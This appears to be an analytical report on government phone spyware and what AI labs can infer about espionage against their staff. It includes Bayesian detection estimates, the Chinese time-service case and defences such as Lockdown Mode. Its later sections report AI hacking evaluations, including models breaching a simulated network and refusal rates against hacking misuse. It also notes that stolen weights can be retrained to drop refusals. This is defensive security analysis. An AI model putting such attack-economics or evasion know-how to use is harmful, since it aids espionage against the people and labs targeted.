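Under Israeli law, a company needs a licence from the Defence Ministry to export spyware such as Pegasus, so the government has a say in which foreign governments become customers. It has used that power for diplomatic reasons. In 2022, the Guardian and the Washington Post reported that Israel had kept Pegasus from Ukraine because it did not want to anger Russia.

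The other is people. CERT-FR says that executives in the Israeli industry often share a background, and that the industry recruits from Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence service. Former members bring skills and contacts. They may also bring their methods, so a tool that Unit 8200 wrote could resemble a vendor's closely enough to confuse an investigator who found it only once. This resemblance is speculation, since nobody has published a phone implant attributed to Unit 8200.

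Neither tie makes Israel the operator of the spyware its vendors export, because the foreign customer still picks the targets. Some foreign officials suspect that Israel can see what other governments collect with Pegasus. NSO denies this, and no public evidence has settled the question.

### Do Israeli services use the same products?

At least one Israeli state body, the police, has acquired commercial spyware. In January 2022, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the police had used Pegasus against Israeli citizens, including protest leaders, without court orders. A government inquiry that August confirmed that the police had a version of Pegasus but found no evidence that they had hacked the people Calcalist named without a court's permission. It also found that the tool could collect more than the courts had authorised.

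The evidence about Israeli intelligence is more circumstantial. In November 2021, the rights group Front Line Defenders reported finding Pegasus on the phones of six Palestinian human rights workers, and Citizen Lab and Amnesty International confirmed the finding. Some of the six worked for organisations that Israel had designated as terrorist groups a few weeks earlier. Four of the phones used Israeli numbers, which NSO has said the exported versions of Pegasus cannot attack. If that is true, an Israeli agency probably targeted those four phones, though none has acknowledged doing so.

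If it is correct, researchers did catch a top-tier state's intelligence service hacking phones, but the case was recorded as another Pegasus infection.

Israel can also listen to calls without hacking phones. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft later cut off some of the services involved. A state that can collect calls from the network, as China also can, has less need to break into each phone. And many of Israeli intelligence's most important targets, such as commanders of armed groups or Iranian officials, are unlikely to take a phone they suspect was hacked to a lab that will publish its findings.

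### Capable governments also buy

A top-tier agency can also be a vendor's customer, since an agency able to carry out these attacks with its own tools may still buy one. Buyers include governments with strong intelligence services. The Atlantic Council counts at least 80 countries that have bought commercial spyware. Fourteen of the European Union's 27 members have bought from NSO alone.

| Buyer | Product | Evidence | Known use |
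|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, United States | Pegasus | Confirmed by the FBI in 2022 | Testing only, according to the FBI |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement, United States | Graphite | A $2 million contract from 2024 | Contract paused for review, then resumed in 2025 |
| Federal Criminal Police Office, Germany | A modified Pegasus | Officials told a parliamentary committee in 2021 | Criminal investigations |
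| AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service | Pegasus | A 2022 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant, not confirmed by the service | A suspected drug lord |
| CNI, the Spanish intelligence service | Pegasus | Accounts of what its head told a closed parliamentary hearing in 2022 | 18 people linked to Catalan independence, with a judge's approval |
| Italian intelligence services | Graphite | A parliamentary report in 2025 | Members of a migrant-rescue group |

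The American and German buyers are police or immigration authorities, not foreign intelligence services. This fits Uren's argument that the NSA has good reason not to share its exploits with the FBI. A government can own excellent tools and still leave some of its agencies to buy from vendors. The purchases therefore prove that top-tier states buy spyware, but not that the NSA or its closest equivalents do. In March 2023, President Biden barred US agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that posed a risk to national security.

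Agencies can also buy surveillance that requires no hacking. The Hacker News reports that Hungarian domestic intelligence and several American police forces have used Webloc, a system that tracks phones through advertising data and was first developed by an Israeli company.

A capable intelligence service may buy spyware to save its own exploits for harder targets, or to have a backup when Apple fixes one of them. It may also want the cover of a product with many customers. CERT-FR, part of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that one government may use several companies' spyware, at once or one after another, to stay anonymous.

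This cover works better when many governments are interested in the target. Almost all of them are interested in a European foreign minister, but few care about a Serbian student activist, so an attack on the activist leaves a short list of suspects.

Buying spyware is a serious risk for a top-tier agency because the vendor may learn whom it is targeting, and NSO needs the Israeli government's goodwill to stay in business. An ally of Israel might accept that risk in a drug case, but Chinese intelligence is very unlikely to enter a target's number into an Israeli company's system.

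### How much does this blur the count?

Of the 13 attacks in the earlier table, 11 used vendors' spyware and one used a suspected agency tool. These figures classify attacks by tool. To see how much a count by operator might differ, one can reclassify the doubtful cases as agency operations and leave out the unexplained WhatsApp attacks of 2025.

| Assumption | Less capable governments | Capable agencies |
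|---|---|---|
| Every vendor case belongs to a less capable government | 11 | 1 |
| Top-tier agencies ran the three vendor campaigns that have no suspected operator | 8 | 4 |
| Spain and Italy also count as capable | 6 | 6 |

The three campaigns are the QuaDream attacks of 2021, BLASTPASS in 2023 and the Graphite attacks on two journalists in 2025. An even split is possible only if every doubtful case goes the same way. That is unlikely because the known victims of these campaigns were mostly journalists, opposition figures and civil-society workers, whom vendors' less capable customers have repeatedly attacked. Counting Spain and Italy as capable is also debatable, because buying a foreign product is weak evidence that a service could have built its own. It is more realistic to move one or two cases to the capable governments, which would leave them with two or three cases and less capable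 governments with about nine or ten.

A count of rows can't show who chose each target in a large campaign. For example, a capable agency could have chosen some of the WhatsApp targets in 2019, and that row would be the same.

The evidence about who built the tools is firmer than the evidence about who used them. No confirmed case involves a zero-click tool that China or Israel built for its own use, regardless of who operated Pegasus and Graphite. An agency that buys one of those products to hide its role also takes on the risk of exposure created by every other customer, so investigators are more likely to find its operation but less likely to identify the agency behind it.

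## What can an AI lab infer when no agency infection has been found?

An AI lab can usually infer very little from never having found an agency's implant on an employee's phone. If the lab would probably have missed an implant, it would expect to find none whether or not an agency had attacked. Nobody has measured how often agencies target labs or how often labs would notice, so the probabilities in these calculations are illustrative.

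### How far silence lowers the odds

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency has targeted its staff's phones, and it would discover such an operation 2% of the time. Among 1,000 labs in this position, agencies would have targeted 500, and ten of those would find out. The other 490 would find nothing, as would the 500 labs that weren't targeted. A lab that has found nothing is therefore one of 990, of which 490 are targets, so its estimate should fall only from 50% to about 49.5%.

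The better labs are at detecting infections, the more a lab can infer from finding none. If labs discover 60% of operations, 300 of the 500 targeted labs find out and 200 don't. A lab that has found nothing is then one of 700, 200 of which were targeted, so its estimate of the chance that it was targeted should fall to about 29%.

If P is the starting estimate, or prior, and d is the chance of discovery, the new estimate is:

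P(1 − d) / (1 − P × d)

This is Bayes' theorem for a search that never raises a false alarm.

| Starting estimate | 2% discovery | 20% discovery | 60% discovery | 90% discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 88% | 78% | 47% |

Until detection becomes very good, a lab's initial estimate of the chance of an agency infection matters more than finding nothing. Suppose two labs each have a 60% chance of discovering an infection if there is one, and neither has found any. If one started with an estimate of 10% and the other with 90%, they can reasonably end up at 4% and 78%.

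A lab that doesn't know its discovery rate can still use the formula. If it thinks 2% and 60% a year are equally likely, the average is 31%, and one clean year lowers a 50% estimate to about 41%. A second clean year lowers it only to about 36%. Each clean year makes it more likely that the lab's checks don't work, so the next one lowers the estimate by less.

### How many operations could have stayed hidden?

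If each agency operation against an AI lab has a 2% chance of exposure and none has been exposed, outsiders can infer at the 95% level only that the total across all labs is between zero and about 150. The chance that N operations all stay hidden is 0.98^N, which drops to 5% at about 150 operations. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation that divides 3 by the chance of exposure: 3 / 0.02 = 150.

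The limit on how many operations could have gone unseen depends heavily on the exposure rate. If each operation had a 60% chance of being exposed, three operations would all stay hidden only about 6% of the time, so finding no infections would rule out more than a handful of operations.

The figure of 150 is an upper bound, not an estimate. Finding no exposed operations is more likely if there were few operations than if there were many. If each operation had a 2% chance of exposure, ten would all stay hidden 82% of the time, and if there were none, there would never be an exposure.

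Finding no traces of infection can leave the odds of one almost unchanged, but it can't raise them. A lab that nobody attacked would also find no traces, and would be slightly more likely to find none than a lab under attack. People make the opposite error when they argue that, because the best agencies leave no traces, a lab that finds none has probably been infected. Anyone who believes that infections are common at AI labs needs some other reason to think so.

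The upper limit also assumes that whether one operation is detected is independent of whether others are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods cannot detect any agency's implants at all. Then the chance of finding no agency infections is at least 50% however many operations there have been, so the calculation gives no upper limit.

### What determines the discovery rate?

A discovery rate as low as 2% is plausible. Rough estimates put the risk of discovery per target at one in 1,400 for the 2019 WhatsApp attacks and one in 3,000 for Triangulation. At those rates, an agency that targeted 20 lab employees would face a total risk of discovery of about 1.4% or 0.7%, respectively.

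A lab that looks for infections the way Kaspersky did could do much better, but it would need time, since Triangulation ran for about four years. If a lab's checks catch 60% of operations within four years, at a steady rate, they catch only about 20% in the first year. If the lab had put the chance of an operation at 50%, finding nothing would lower it to 44% for an operation that began a year ago and to 29% for one that began four years ago.

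An agency may also prefer to target an employee's personal phone, which the security team may never see. For the phones the lab can examine, the detection rate depends on how often it checks them, whether it looks beyond known traces and whether it keeps network records.

A lab could partly measure how well its investigators detect implants by having a trusted team put harmless test implants on some phones and counting how many the investigators find. If they find six out of ten, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A clean record would then lower a 50% starting estimate of infection to somewhere between 42% and 11%. An agency's implant is also likely to be harder to find than a test implant, so the test would probably overstate the lab's ability to detect one.

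A lab can check its scans more easily by seeing whether they detect ordinary spyware. Smalley reports that iVerify found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans at businesses in 2026. At that rate, a lab that ran 4,000 scans would expect about three detections and would have only a 6% chance of finding none. A lab with no detections may have unusually well-patched phones, or its scans may be missing infections. If it finds an infection, the attacker is most likely a thief, as in most of the cases iVerify detected.

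### Private discovery and public exposure

A lab's own clean record can be stronger evidence than a clean public record, because some discoveries are never published. Suppose 30% of operations against labs are discovered but only one in five of those discoveries is published, so that 6% of operations become public. If the starting estimate that an operation has occurred is 50%, it falls to 41% for a lab that would hear of any discovery, but only to about 48% for an outsider who relies on the news.

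Apple sends its threat notifications to the user and does not mention telling employers, so a lab may learn of a warning only if the employee reports it. A lab can therefore raise its discovery rate without new forensic skill by asking its staff to report every notification.

Governments may know more than either the lab or Apple. An intelligence service that has broken into a rival's systems could learn whom the rival is targeting, but warning the lab might reveal how the service found out. If it does warn the lab, it may ask the lab to keep quiet.

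The autumn 2026 round of Apple notifications gives some idea of how little becomes public. It reached people in 99 countries, so it had at least 99 recipients. When Smalley reported on it on November 2, at least two had shared their warnings publicly: Ragıp Soylu and Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese documentary filmmaker. Others may have come forward later. Both men are journalists, who can use publicity to defend their work. An engineer at an AI company may have a confidentiality agreement and a nervous employer, which would discourage going public.

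According to Citizen Lab, John Scott-Railton made the same point about the August round, saying that there was a "huge notification iceberg" behind every public notification. His metaphor is reasonable, though nobody outside Apple knows how many notifications have not been made public.

International Business Times UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026) reports that Germany confirmed Apple's warnings to members of parliament and government officials, without any confirmed infections. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*, a Ukrainian soldier who received a warning in August says he knows of others in the military who did too. Officials and soldiers are plausible targets for an intelligence agency, but these reports don't establish who attacked them.

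Publication takes time even when everyone involved wants it. Citizen Lab published the Serbian student activist's case at least seven months after the infection. A lab that wants to study an intruder quietly, or that fears for its reputation, could wait much longer or never publish.

### Did someone attack phones at AI companies?

The closest thing to a public case is a suspected Chinese attack through iMessage, which iVerify reported in June 2025 and Apple denies. iVerify named the flaw NICKNAME, and people at AI companies were reportedly among those affected.

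The published accounts differ on several points that matter to an AI lab. The table compares iVerify's announcement, its technical report *What’s in a (Nick)name*, and Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025).

| Detail | iVerify's announcement | iVerify's technical report | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to AI | "A.I. companies" | "Tech companies" | One AI company |
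| Phones with the distinctive crashes | Four | Not stated | Three |
| Phones with signs of a successful attack | Two | At least one | Not stated |
| Share of all crash logs | 0.0001%, or under 0.001% | 0.0016%, or under 0.001% | Not stated |

None of them identifies the AI company or companies, or indicates whether a phone from an AI company was among those with signs of a successful attack. So even if iVerify is right about the attacks, there is little evidence that someone got into an AI company employee's phone.

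The suspicious crashes are also less unusual than their tiny share of the logs makes them seem, because the process that handles iMessage rarely crashed for any reason. According to the technical report, all of that process's crashes made up 0.0042% of the logs. The suspicious ones, which involved a nickname update, made up 0.0016%, more than a third of the total.

iVerify's better argument is about who owned the phones. It saw the crashes only on phones belonging to people whom a sophisticated attacker might plausibly target. If 5% of its users were such people, four phones chosen at random would all belong to them only once in 160,000 tries. But iVerify seems to have noticed what the owners had in common after it found the crashes, and the category is broad enough to include campaign staff, journalists, tech executives and officials. If it covered 30% of users, the chance would be about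 one in 120. People in these jobs may also exchange messages with more people, and so receive more of the updates that can trigger the bug.

The evidence from one phone is harder to dismiss. About 20 seconds after a crash, folders that hold iMessage attachments began changing, and investigators later found them empty. This happened outside business hours, and attackers have cleaned up in a similar way in confirmed cases. iVerify acknowledges that the owner might have deleted messages in bulk. It says the folders changed twice, each time 20 seconds after a crash, but its timeline lists a crash log only for the first occasion. The second set of changes came 80 days later, and one urgent crash submission was recorded the following day.

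To use the suspected method, an attacker would also have needed a way around a restriction on sending nickname updates. iVerify says the phone could process updates from strangers, but in its tests it could send one only between people who had already been in contact. The investigators also received the phones too late to recover other parts of a possible exploit chain. The technical report expresses "moderate confidence" that someone tried to exploit the phones and that at least one attempt succeeded.

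NowSecure (2025), another mobile security company, found the analysis credible and saw similarities to earlier zero-click attacks such as FORCEDENTRY. This second opinion is useful, but it concerns the same crash evidence, and both companies sell protection against phone attacks.

Apple also has an interest in the answer, but it has far more data. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told Axios that Apple's data from iPhones pointed to a "conventional software bug". He said iVerify had not provided "meaningful technical evidence" for its claims. Finding the same crashes on many ordinary people's phones would largely settle the matter in Apple's favour, but Apple has not published the data that would let outsiders check.

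Some reports also overstate the link to China. Rocky Cole of iVerify told Axios that Chinese state-linked groups had previously surveilled or hacked the known potential targets, and SecurityWeek reported that Chinese state hackers had targeted all of them before. But iVerify's announcement also includes people whose only link was business or activism that might have interested Beijing.

A lab can treat NICKNAME as weak evidence of an attack. If the lab had put the chance that somebody attacked these phones at 10%, and it thinks the published findings are three times as likely after an attack as after an ordinary bug, it should raise its estimate to 25%. Its estimate that an agency attacked an AI company's phone should be lower, because the attacker could have been a vendor's customer and the targets could have been the politicians and officials instead. The 10% and the ratio of three are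 both guesses, and a reader who trusts Apple's data might choose a ratio close to one, which would leave the estimate at about 10%.

Between then and early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a spyware infection on an AI lab employee's phone, and no named employee seems to have announced receiving an Apple notification. Few recipients come forward, so this lowers the odds only slightly.

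The closest parallel comes from the exploit trade. TechCrunch's *Apple alerts exploit developer that his iPhone was targeted with government spyware* reports that Apple warned a man it calls Gibson, who had developed iPhone zero-days at Trenchant. Three sources told TechCrunch that other exploit and spyware developers had received similar warnings within a few months. This is good evidence that attackers target technical staff for what they know or can reach, as well as targeting journalists and dissidents, but it doesn't show who the attackers were.

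### What should the starting estimate be?

When detection is poor, finding no infection barely changes the odds that there is one, so a lab's conclusion depends mostly on how likely it thought an agency infection was beforehand. That estimate should be higher if there is evidence that states want labs' secrets, and lower if there is evidence that they have easier ways to get them.

There is plenty of evidence that foreign spies are interested in AI labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation into how technology companies are responding to foreign spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. These hires show that the labs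 take espionage seriously, but they may be reacting to a general warning rather than to attacks they have seen.

Much of the evidence also concerns methods that don't involve hacking a phone. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer faces charges of secretly installing a recording device. The charges don't prove that the engineer did it or that a state was behind the device. But anyone who can put a recorder in the room where staff discuss their work has less need to turn on a phone's microphone.

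The Chinese phishing campaign of July 2026 is weaker evidence about labs than its coverage suggests. According to the headline of Greig's article, the hackers targeted AI firms, but the AI experts in the article worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. The bait was about AI policy and export controls, so the hackers may have been more interested in the US government's plans than in how to build a model.

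A lab can also lower its starting estimate by making its phones harder to attack. Lockdown Mode is an optional iPhone setting that turns off some features attackers have used to deliver spyware. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, Apple says it knows of no successful attack on a phone with the setting turned on. Staff with sensitive access have good reason to use it, but Apple can count only the attacks it has learned about, so its statement has the same weakness as a lab's clean record.

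## What could an agency gain from lab employees' phones, and what would exposure cost it?

An agency that infects an AI lab employee's phone could collect the employee's passwords, listen to meetings and learn enough about the employee's private life to recruit or blackmail them, though it won't find the lab's model weights on the phone. The risk of exposure probably does little to deter an agency. If discovery is rare, the expected loss from having an exploit exposed is small compared with the value of a leading lab's secrets, and AI tools that find software flaws may be reducing that loss further by making exploits easier to replace.

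### What a phone gives away

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are stored on servers in data centres, and staff have no reason to carry such large files on a phone. To steal them, an agency needs an account or computer that can reach those servers and a way to copy the files out unnoticed, and an employee's phone mostly helps with getting the account.

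Suppose an agency infects the phone of Ben, an engineer who maintains the computers on which a lab trains its models.

| What Ben's phone provides | How the agency could use it | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords and open accounts | Read his work email, chats and documents | Keeping work accounts off the phone |
| Login codes and approval requests | Log in to his work computer as Ben | A separate physical login key |
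| Microphone | Listen to meetings | Leaving phones outside the room |
| Location and calendar | Learn whom he meets and when his home is empty | Leaving the phone behind for sensitive trips |
| Private messages and photos | Find a debt, an affair or a grievance to exploit | Making it safe for staff to report an approach |

An agency can steal some secrets from a phone alone. A lab may spend months on experiments to reach a finding that fits in two sentences. If a researcher explains it to a colleague over lunch with an infected phone on the table, the agency can hear it through the microphone, however well the lab protects its servers.

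### The attack on China's time service

On October 19, 2025, China accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time. This is the most detailed public account of an agency using employees' phones to get into their employer's computers, but it comes from the victim's own government, and the part about the phones has the least evidence.

Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* carries the technical report by CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team. According to CNCERT, the attackers used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to copy contacts, texts, photos and locations from the phones of more than ten employees. They got the login for an office computer from the phone of one of these employees, a network administrator.

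| Period | What CNCERT says happened | Evidence it published |
|---|---|---|
| March 24, 2022 to April 11, 2023 | Attacks on more than ten phones | None from the phones |
| September 2022 | Theft of the office computer's login | None from the phone |
| April 11 to August 3, 2023 | More than 80 remote logins to that computer | An outline of the attack on August 3 |
| August 2023 to March 2024 | Early malware on the administrator's computer | Records of someone switching off its antivirus software |
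| March to April 2024 | Three main tools and more than 20 add-on modules | Technical details and a comparison with an NSA tool |
| May to July 2024 | Attacks on a login server and a firewall | Network data from June 13 |

CNCERT identifies the phone attacks as part of Operation Triangulation. The link is plausible because the dates fall within the period Kaspersky described, and Kaspersky had found that the implant could copy passwords saved on an iPhone. But CNCERT published no traces from the phones and did not name their brand. The blog Malagis points out that CNCERT also did not explain how the attackers got the computer's login from the phone. Kaspersky's findings had been public for more than two years when China made its accusation, so an account that matches them is weak evidence without matching traces.

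The Ministry of State Security's account gives slightly later starting dates than CNCERT's. Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, reports them as March 25, 2022 for the phones, a day later, and April 18, 2023 for the computers, a week later. The two accounts probably draw on the same investigation, so their broad agreement doesn't confirm either of them.

The evidence about the computers is better. CNCERT found that one tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. Other hackers could have copied the published version, but CNCERT says the developers built the new modules between 2016 and 2018. Any module that really dates from 2016 would point to people who had the code before the leak, most likely the NSA, but a file's build date is easy to fake.

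Antiy says the American security company SentinelOne complained that Chinese reports on US hacking contain no captured network traffic. CNCERT did include some network data and a list of the attackers' servers, but the list starts in August 2023, after the alleged phone attacks had ended. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that neither China's allies nor private researchers had backed the accusation. The NSA told The Record that it "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations.

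Someone skilled probably broke into the time service's computers, and the NSA is a reasonable suspect. The claim that the attackers got in through a phone rests on CNCERT's word.

It is also unclear when China found out. Huanqiu's *先后启用42款特种武器 “北京时间”遭美国网攻更多细节曝光* repeats a claim that the security services noticed the intrusion from the start. If so, they let the attackers operate for more than two years, perhaps to study them. It seems more likely that they found the phone infections after Kaspersky published its findings, and that the claim is a boast. Either way, they waited about 15 months after the last activity CNCERT lists before going public.

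If CNCERT's account is right, the attackers stole the administrator's login in September 2022 and were still using it two months after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation. Apple's fixes closed the way into the phones but couldn't change the stolen password. A lab that finds an infected phone should therefore replace every password and login key that was on it, even if the infection is old.

### Attackers often choose the personal phone

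Over the past three years, ANSSI, CERT-FR's parent agency, has investigated several infected phones that belonged to senior officials and to executives in strategic industries. CERT-FR reports that in most cases the attackers targeted the victim's personal phone.

CERT-FR doesn't give the number of cases or say which governments were responsible. Many cases reached ANSSI because the owner received a warning from a company such as Apple, so infections that triggered no warning are probably missing. Still, a lab that examined only company phones would have missed most of the infections ANSSI found, and employees carry their personal phones into the same rooms as their work phones.

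CERT-FR also says that ANSSI has not yet seen anyone hack a phone specifically to break into a computer later, which is a reason not to treat the Time Service Center as a typical case. But the remark comes in a passage about criminals, and an investigator who has only the phone may never learn how the attacker later used a stolen password. The attackers may also have wanted only the victims' messages and conversations.

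### Which defences have evidence behind them?

ANSSI has tested the iPhone's Lockdown Mode, but CERT-FR doesn't give the results. The best public evidence of how well it works comes from real attacks. Citizen Lab reported in 2023 that it had never seen the PWNYOURHOME exploit succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode, and Apple confirmed that the setting would have blocked BLASTPASS. Google found that the Coruna kit stops its attack when it detects Lockdown Mode, which leaves the phone uninfected. Coruna's developers may have known that their exploits would fail, or they may not have wanted to risk using them on a cautious target.

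None of these cases shows that Lockdown Mode would stop an agency's newest zero-click exploit. It should make such an exploit harder to build, because the phone automatically processes fewer kinds of data from strangers. It blocks most message attachments and can break some websites. Users can exempt individual apps and sites, but each exemption restores some of the risk.

A physical login key, a small device containing a secret that never leaves it, protects against stolen passwords. When Ben logs in, the lab's server sends a random number, the key signs it with the secret, and the server checks the signature. An agency that has copied Ben's password from his phone still can't log in without the key. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare entered their passwords on a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't get into their accounts because Cloudflare also required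 a physical key.

This protection is much weaker if the phone is the key, because an attacker who controls the phone may be able to approve the login. CERT-FR recommends generating login codes in an app instead of receiving them by text message. That helps against criminals who trick a phone company into transferring the victim's number, but an implant with full control of the phone could copy the codes. A physical key also can't protect work email that is already open on the phone.

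CERT-FR advises people never to use a personal phone for work and to leave phones outside the room when they discuss sensitive subjects. Airplane mode is not enough, because spyware can record the meeting and send the recording later. Leaving phones outside works however good the attacker's exploit is and needs no forensic skill, but it doesn't protect conversations where people have their phones with them, such as at lunch.

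Regular restarts force the operator to keep reinfecting the phone. CERT-FR recommends turning the phone off and then on again, because some spyware can fake a restart. If 20 employees did this every day, an agency that wanted continuous access to all their phones would have to infect them 7,300 times a year.

The remaining measures help a lab find an infection after it has happened. When researchers publish the servers a new tool uses, a lab can search for them in its old network records, which were essential to Kaspersky's investigation. A lab that kept its records for 90 days could have checked for Triangulation only back to early March 2023, when the campaign was already about four years old.

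Regular forensic checks can also find old infections, since traces of Pegasus lasted for months on the Serbian student's phone. Employees may reasonably refuse to let their employer examine their private messages, so an outside lab could do the checks and tell the employer only whether it found spyware.

### What labs claim about top-tier states

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. A lab at level 3 should be able to stop most cybercrime groups and malicious insiders. Level 4 extends this to ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 to the operations the most capable states treat as top priorities.

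RAND assumed that a level 5 attack would involve up to 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. It judged that no lab could yet secure itself against such an attack and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. For a level 4 attack, it assumed a budget of up to $10 million. Buying a zero-click exploit chain for the operation could use up much of that, but an agency that already owned one could use it at little extra cost.

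The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state groups, and it did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic may have strengthened its defences since then.

In OpenAI's tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users more closely. These measures protect against customers who misuse the model through OpenAI's service, but a thief who had copied the weights could run the model without that monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing.

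No leading lab seems to have said publicly that it could protect its weights from a top-priority operation by a top-tier state. This doesn't prove that none could, because a lab might have good reasons not to describe its strongest defences. RAND's levels concern weights, and a lab could protect those very well but still lose research ideas through the phones in its meeting rooms.

### What discovery would cost the agency

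An agency that risks an exploit on a lab's staff could lose two things if someone discovers the attack. It would have to replace the exploit, and it would lose the intelligence that the exploit was bringing in until the replacement was ready. If p is the chance of discovery, R the cost of a replacement and A the value of the lost intelligence, then:

Expected loss = p × (R + A)

Suppose replacing an exploit would cost $5 million and take six months. The agency uses it in several operations, which together produce intelligence worth $40 million a year. Six months without it would cost $20 million, so discovery would cost $25 million in total. The expected loss is $500,000 if the chance of discovery is 2%, and $15 million if it is 60%.

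These figures are invented, and no agency can price intelligence this precisely, but they show how weak a deterrent the threat of a rare loss can be. If the lab's secrets were worth $10 million to the agency, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 40% before the expected loss outweighed the gain. If they were worth $100 million, the gain would exceed the loss even if discovery were certain, provided the agency got the secrets before anyone noticed, and Triangulation's operators had about four years to do that.

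The agency would also have lost the exploit eventually, so exposure only shortens the exploit's useful life. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* cites an earlier RAND finding that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. If the chance of losing an exploit is the same every year, an average one has about a 13% chance of becoming useless within a year even if nobody catches the agency using it.

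An exploit also keeps some of its value after the flaw is fixed. In September 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the software that draws images and documents on its devices. Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, reports that Meta had discovered it. By October, someone had published code that triggered the flaw. The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026) notes that this code could write to memory it shouldn't reach but did not take control of the phone. The original attackers could still use the flaw against anyone who hadn't installed the fix. If a lab's staff update within days, an exploit loses most of its remaining value against them.

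Exposure seems to do little diplomatic harm, at least when the target has military uses. The Record notes that countries don't usually treat spying on military capabilities as a breach of international law. Fortune's *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports that after the Time Service Center accusation, the US Embassy criticised China's hacking and did not address the claim.

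Stealing from a private AI company could have more serious consequences, such as sanctions or criminal charges, but only if someone publicly identifies the agency. If the chance of discovery is 2% and one discovery in five leads to a public accusation, the agency has a 0.4% chance of being accused.

Exposure would harm an agency more if investigators could use one discovery to find its other operations, which might be possible if the agency used the same implant in all of them. The agency could reduce that risk by using separate tools against AI labs, though this would cost more money.

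Modest improvements in a lab's detection are therefore unlikely to deter an agency. In the example, doubling the chance of discovery from 2% to 4% adds only $500,000 to the agency's expected loss. Keeping phones out of important meetings could cut the agency's gain by far more. Better detection is still worthwhile because finding an attack early limits what the lab loses, even if the risk of discovery didn't deter the agency.

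### Does AI make an exploit cheaper to lose?

An exploit's price depends partly on how long skilled people take to find a flaw and learn to use it. RUSI puts the price of an exploit for an unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and says finding and developing one has often taken months or years. AI models can now do parts of this work much faster.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published strong evidence of this on December 1, 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

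| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because a setup error gave the models extra access at the start and nobody was actively defending the network.

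AISI tested the models against company computers, and an up-to-date phone is a different kind of target. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. OpenAI says one way a model can meet that definition is to develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. Such models could therefore probably help find flaws in phones, but none of these tests measured that.

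Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that GPT models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra solved all of the individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In challenges that involved avoiding detection, the score rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. If this pattern holds for phones, AI will give agencies more exploits without making each attack harder to detect.

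AI also helps defenders find flaws before an agency can use them. According to RUSI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Android phones run on a version of that kernel. If one of those fixes covers a flaw an agency has kept secret, the agency loses the exploit even if nobody has detected its attacks.

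The shorter an exploit's expected life, the more reason an agency has to use it soon. With an average life of 6.9 years and a constant risk of loss, an exploit has about an 87% chance of surviving another year, so an agency can wait for an important target. If the average life fell to one year, that chance would be about 37%, and the agency would do better to use the exploit immediately against its most valuable targets, which could well include people at leading AI labs.

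The effect on deterrence depends on whether AI makes exploits easier or harder to replace. The next table extends the invented example, in which the agency's operations produce intelligence worth $40 million a year.

| Cost and time to replace the exploit | Loss if discovered | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million, six months | $25 million | $500,000 | $5 million |
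| $500,000, two weeks | About $2 million | About $40,000 | About $400,000 |
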